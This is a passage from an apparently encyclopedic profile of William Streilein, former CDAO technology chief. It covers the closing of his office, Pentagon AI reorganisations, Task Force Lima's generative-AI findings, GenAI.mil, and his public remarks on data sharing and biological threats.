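The CDAO had not chosen anyone to fill in when it announced Streilein's departure, but a spokesperson told Vincent that it would do so before he left. No successor's name appears in later coverage, and the February 2025 chart gives job titles without names.

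The post had been eliminated by July 2025. According to budget documents for fiscal 2026, the chief technology officer "no longer exists or manages resources", and MeriTalk noticed that the directorate was already missing from the CDAO's website. A CDAO official attributed the change to the Trump administration's efficiency drive and said it would have "minimal mission impact" because each directorate had its own technical staff. The official would not say what had happened to the employees, the work or the money.

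There is only weak evidence that this was a judgment on Streilein's office. The administration was cutting staff across the government, and many senior people were leaving the CDAO at the time. An official defending a cut also has reason to say that it did no harm. The explanation is still plausible, because the scaffolding work had depended heavily on people such as Lugo, and the directorates could have continued it without a central technology office.

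On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made the CDAO report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the top of the department. The CDAO (2025) presented the move as a way to "accelerate Department-wide AI transformation", and supporters argued that it would bring research and practical use closer together. The Congressional Research Service called it "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the JAIC's first director, thought the armed forces would take it to mean that AI "isn't a priority".

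Shanahan's worry had a precedent. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, once reported to the same under secretary, and senior officials reportedly said that this "impeded its influence". Congress later required the unit to report directly to the secretary. But Andrew Mapes, then the CDAO's acting second-in-command, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the new arrangement let the office move "much more quickly". He had seen the change from inside, though he was not a neutral judge of it.

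By January 2026 the under secretary, Emil Michael, was the department's only chief technology officer and oversaw six innovation organizations, including the CDAO, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*. Michael had Streilein's old title, but his was a different and more senior job, with authority over the technical direction of the entire department.

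The CDAO's leadership also kept changing. Douglas Matty headed it from April to December 2025, Mapes filled in, and Cameron Stanley, from Amazon Web Services, took over in 2026, as MeriTalk reported. In September 2026, CDAO's *Leadership* page listed nine people but no chief technology officer. One of them, David Jin, had previously led a division for AI assessment and assurance, where he developed the department's approach to evaluating large language models. Work close to Streilein's interests had therefore continued after his office closed.

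In November 2026 the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, in an announcement that Newsroom America dates to November 13. The change followed an order from President Trump that federal agencies call AI "super intelligence", and did not mark any technical advance. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office then removed most of its leaders from its website, leaving only Stanley and Mapes. Pentagon spokespersons declined to describe the other senior posts, so outsiders can no longer check who has taken over the work of Streilein's former office.

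## Public remarks: generative AI, trust and data sharing

In December 2023 Streilein said that the Defense Department's path to adopting AI was "guided by trust and responsibility", according to DoD (2023). He added that his office had found nearly 200 possible uses for generative AI through Task Force Lima.

The sentence about trust reads like a news writer's summary, so the exact words may not be his. The idea was already department policy. On November 2, Deputy Secretary Hicks had presented an AI strategy that put assurance and responsible AI among the department's basic needs, and DOD reported her saying that "unsafe systems are ineffective systems". Streilein was promoting that strategy, and he gave nearly all his known talks from 2022 to 2024 as an official, so they are better evidence of the CDAO's public message than of his private opinions.

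### What he said about generative AI

Streilein spoke at least twice on December 14, 2023, at an intelligence technology conference in Portland, Oregon, and in a webinar run by GovExec, a media company for government readers. In the webinar, which MeriTalk quoted at length, he said generative AI appealed to the department because it could help with "huge amounts of data", from planning documents to imagery. But he said there was still a lot to learn about it, and that in defense "the consequences are perhaps higher".

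The main risk Streilein named was leaks. Text typed into a commercial chatbot goes to the provider's computers, and he said that any sensitive information in it "has basically been leaked". That is true even if the provider never trains a model on the text. A month earlier, at a conference in Honolulu, he had asked how the department could use a model "that is so powerful, but we can't share our data with it", according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Sees Data as a Product Amid AI Development*.

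He said staff could, for the time being, experiment with data that was neither classified nor sensitive. The CDAO was also looking into what it would take to host its own model at various classification levels. He thought smaller models might be enough for some jobs and called the department's work on them "very promising", but how small they could be was still unknown.

DoD's article said the office had "identified" nearly 200 uses, but in the webinar Streilein said it had "collected" them by asking people around the department for their favorite ideas, and that it was still assessing which ones the technology could handle. The number therefore shows the level of interest in generative AI rather than what it could do. Many of the ideas were also alike. In February 2024 the head of the task force estimated that 60% of them were for a chatbot, according to Nextgov's *DOD’s generative AI task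 force looks for ‘blind spots’* (2024).

Streilein complained in Honolulu that "we are plagued by hype," which he said kept people from seeing AI as simply a technology that "makes sense of data".

### Task Force Lima

CDAO (2023) announced the task force on August 10, 2023. Hicks had ordered its creation. Captain Lugo, who also led the scaffolding project, commanded it from the algorithmic warfare directorate. Streilein ran a different part of the CDAO, so "his office" in the December article must mean the CDAO as a whole.

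Lugo had a core team of about 15 people and close to 500 contacts elsewhere, according to DefenseScoop's *Inside Task Force Lima’s exploration of 180-plus generative AI use cases*. He planned 18 months of work in three phases. In the first, "learn", the team asked military units what they wanted from generative AI and what they were already doing with it. In "accelerate", it would work with projects already under way and collect evidence on risks and testing. In "guide", it would hand its results to a council of CDAO officials, who would decide on policy. The task force could not publish official guidance itself.

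The team also had to produce the maturity model that Streilein was asking industry to help develop, which is the clearest overlap between its work and his. Lugo compared the maturity model to self-driving cars, which may be ready for one kind of road and not for another. A generative AI model that summarizes personnel rules adequately might still be too unreliable to summarize intelligence reports. The CDAO's leaders had given the task force the job of producing the maturity model, and Streilein was one of them, so he may have helped define the job, though there is no public account of his doing so.

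Hicks was blunter than Streilein about the technology. She told reporters in November 2023 that most commercial systems built on language models "aren't yet technically mature enough" to meet the department's ethical principles. She still saw value in more than 180 uses under human oversight, such as debugging software and speeding up battle damage analysis. The Space Force had already told its staff to stop using web-based tools such as ChatGPT temporarily because of data security concerns. Lugo defended its right to do so but wanted his team to keep experimenting cautiously with public models, a position close to Streilein's.

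By March 2024 the task force had close to 230 proposed uses, MeriTalk reported. It was also testing tools in a series of military exercises. In one test, staff from several commands had to use AI to quickly recommend how to move supplies. Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who ran the exercises, said language models could save "hundreds and hundreds of hours", but the late defense budget had slowed the work. Lugo said the department was only a week or two behind industry. He credited companies for being open with his team, so he probably meant that the department knew about new models quickly, not that it could use them.

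The task force's final findings were much less cheerful about that. According to CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024), published that December, even the most advanced trials were short of computing power. The summary paired such problems with fairly practical recommendations:

| Problem | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Models make things up, cannot explain their answers, have security flaws and are hard to test | Put testers inside trial projects, and give users plain guidance on what the models can and can't do |
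| Computing power is scarce and expensive | Tell suppliers how much classified cloud computing the department expects to need |
| Purchasing rules suit hardware, not software that keeps changing | Write a separate strategy for buying and maintaining generative AI |
| Security approval takes too long | Give language models provisional approval on the main cloud services |
| Staff may type sensitive information into commercial tools | Expand secure tools such as NIPRGPT and CamoGPT |

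The summary also lists "classification by aggregation", which happens when several harmless facts together reveal a secret. For example, one unit's fuel order may be unclassified, while a hundred orders together show where an operation will start. This complicates Streilein's advice to experiment with unclassified data, because someone could follow it in every question and still reveal classified information.

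The CDAO released the summary about four months after it announced his departure, and no individual's name appears in it. The recommendation on secure tools matches his worry about leaks, but the Space Force had the same worry, so the match is weak evidence that he influenced it. The task force was somewhat less enthusiastic about in-house models than he had been. It advised the department to use commercial products and save its own research for military tasks that those products couldn't do.

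### From trials to GenAI.mil

The CDAO closed Task Force Lima in December 2024 and replaced it with the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell. The cell began with four generative AI trials, run with the Defense Innovation Unit, according to Clark in *DOD's Chief AI Officer Launches Rapid Capability Cell, Frontier AI Pilots*. The CDAO's *AI RAPID CAPABILITIES CELL* explains that the cell took its priorities from the task force's list of uses, which ranged from operational planning and cyber operations to personnel and legal work.

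A year later, in December 2025, the department launched GenAI.mil, a platform for its whole workforce that initially offered Google's Gemini for Government. On December 12, about two years after Streilein's webinar, a poster at the Pentagon said employees were "highly encouraged" to use the platform, DefenseScoop reported. The department later added ChatGPT. The Air Force shut down NIPRGPT, one of the tools Task Force Lima had wanted to expand, to make way for GenAI.mil, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

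By June 2026 more than 1.3 million people in the department had used GenAI.mil and entered tens of millions of prompts, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. That is roughly 15 to 75 prompts each over about half a year, so many were probably occasional users. A Pentagon official said some tasks now took days instead of months, but called the evidence "anecdotes". Experts interviewed by Air & Space Forces Magazine also expected more efficient work, but warned of risks if users did not stay vigilant.

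Generative AI is in everyday use at the Pentagon in late 2026, and the CDAO's stated aim this year has been an "AI-first" warfighting force. In 2024, Streilein told a Navy technology conference that nobody should expect AI to come off the shelf "ready to use like a toaster", Federal News Network reported. He wanted repeated trials in which users explained what needed to change. GenAI.mil comes much closer to being usable off the shelf. His caution was reasonable for the models of the time, and current ones are far better, though users still have to check their output.

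### Sharing data inside the department and with allies

Streilein talked about data at least as often as about AI. In a webinar on March 14, probably in 2023, he said the biggest obstacle inside the department was that many people couldn't get at existing data. Dille of MeriTalk quoted him blaming antiquated systems, access controls and policy, but conceding that the restrictions were "all for good reason".

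One remedy was to copy the data into one place. Streilein praised the Advana program, which already did this for hundreds of business systems, but he doubted that the approach could cover everything. He preferred "federation", which leaves data where it is and lets people query it if their role permits. A logistics analyst could then combine Navy repair records with Army fuel records without anyone building a joint database. He said federation would also make it easier to add new technology later.

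The department had long called data a strategic asset, and in Honolulu he asked, "what do you do with assets? You hoard them." He wanted officials to treat data as a product instead, so that they would have customers to satisfy. At the Navy conference he said the CDAO would promote "good patterns" for organizing data, because "standards" sounded "a little bit draconian". Patterns are easier to accept than standards, but offices can also ignore them more easily, and those that are hoarding their data have little reason to adopt them.

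Even accessible data needs work before a model can learn from it. Streilein called labeling the biggest and most expensive challenge ahead because people still did it better than machines. He said the Army's Project Linchpin, which was building AI pipelines across the service, was one of the first trials of the CDAO's scaffolding.

On June 26, 2024, he discussed sharing data with companies and foreign partners at an online event held by the news site Defense One. The main barrier was classification, according to Vergun (2024), in *DOD, Partners Find Data Sharing Challenging*. "It's more of a policy challenge, to be honest," Streilein said, since the technology for sharing had existed for a while. Officials were discussing how to separate the parts of a data set that need special protection from those they could share as they are. He cited Ukraine and Israel as examples where the need to share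 information had sped up those discussions, but he didn't describe any particular exchange of data.

Streilein may have made the technical side sound too easy. His own complaint about antiquated systems suggests technology was an obstacle inside the department, and a data set is hard to divide safely when facts that are harmless separately can reveal a secret together. But he was probably right that better software alone would not persuade two governments to trust each other with their data.

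At the same event he recommended training for senior leaders, Vergun reported. The department had recently started three- or four-day courses at MIT, Johns Hopkins University and the Naval Postgraduate School. He said that the more leaders know about AI, "the better decisions they can make" about using it.

### Distrust, attacks and biology

Streilein took no public position on whether people could lose control of advanced AI. He came closest in a remark from April 2024 or earlier, when he said of AI, "It's a capability, it's a technology. It's not SkyNet." Skynet is the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He was talking about public resistance to AI, which he hoped to reduce by training and informing users, according to ExecutiveBiz's *CDAO CTO William Streilein*. He was dismissing a popular fear about the systems of the day, so the remark is weak evidence of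 what he thought much more capable systems might do.

Training can correct mistaken fears, but some of the distrust was justified. Task Force Lima found that language models made things up and were hard to test. The CDAO also published a toolkit for checking AI projects against ethical standards and planned to add model contract language.

Streilein was more specific about threats after he left the Pentagon. At the GBEF EDGE Security Summit in 2025, after returning to Lincoln Laboratory, he warned that easier tools for biological design were "lowering barriers for malicious actors or state adversaries", according to Zoldi's *The Intersection of AI and Biosciences*. This is the closest he came to discussing catastrophic misuse. The article also mentions automated pathogen creation and "biotech terrorism", but those phrases are Zoldi's. Streilein didn't estimate how likely such an attack was,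 and he isn't on record as asking for limits on the tools.

Streilein sorted biological threats into three layers. The physical layer covers dangers such as the deliberate release of a pathogen. The "representational" layer is biological data, which an attacker can steal or alter from anywhere once it is digital. In the "cognitive" layer, AI systems influence people's decisions, and an attacker can corrupt the training data or design inputs that get past a detector. He said altered data could lead to wrong diagnoses or delay a drug trial.

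The cognitive layer also matters in battlefield medicine, another of Streilein's subjects. He described a Lincoln Laboratory program in which AI finds an artery for emergency treatment, and said AI could guide people without medical training through such care. A human would still hold the instrument, but would probably know too little to notice if someone had tampered with the system. Streilein also said generative AI was "up to four times better" than a doctor at some diagnoses, but acknowledged that the finding needed further validation.

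Streilein is not known to have commented on autonomous weapons, how much human judgment their use requires, or whether governments should regulate AI. This is weak evidence about his opinions, because a Pentagon technology officer would normally leave such questions to the department's political leaders. No critic or fellow official appears to have disputed him by name.

He has been freer to speak since he joined Noblis but seems to have said very little. His only known statement since then is in the company's October 2025 announcement, where he praised Noblis for putting "ethics and public benefit at the core" of its technology, the kind of praise new executives usually give their employers.
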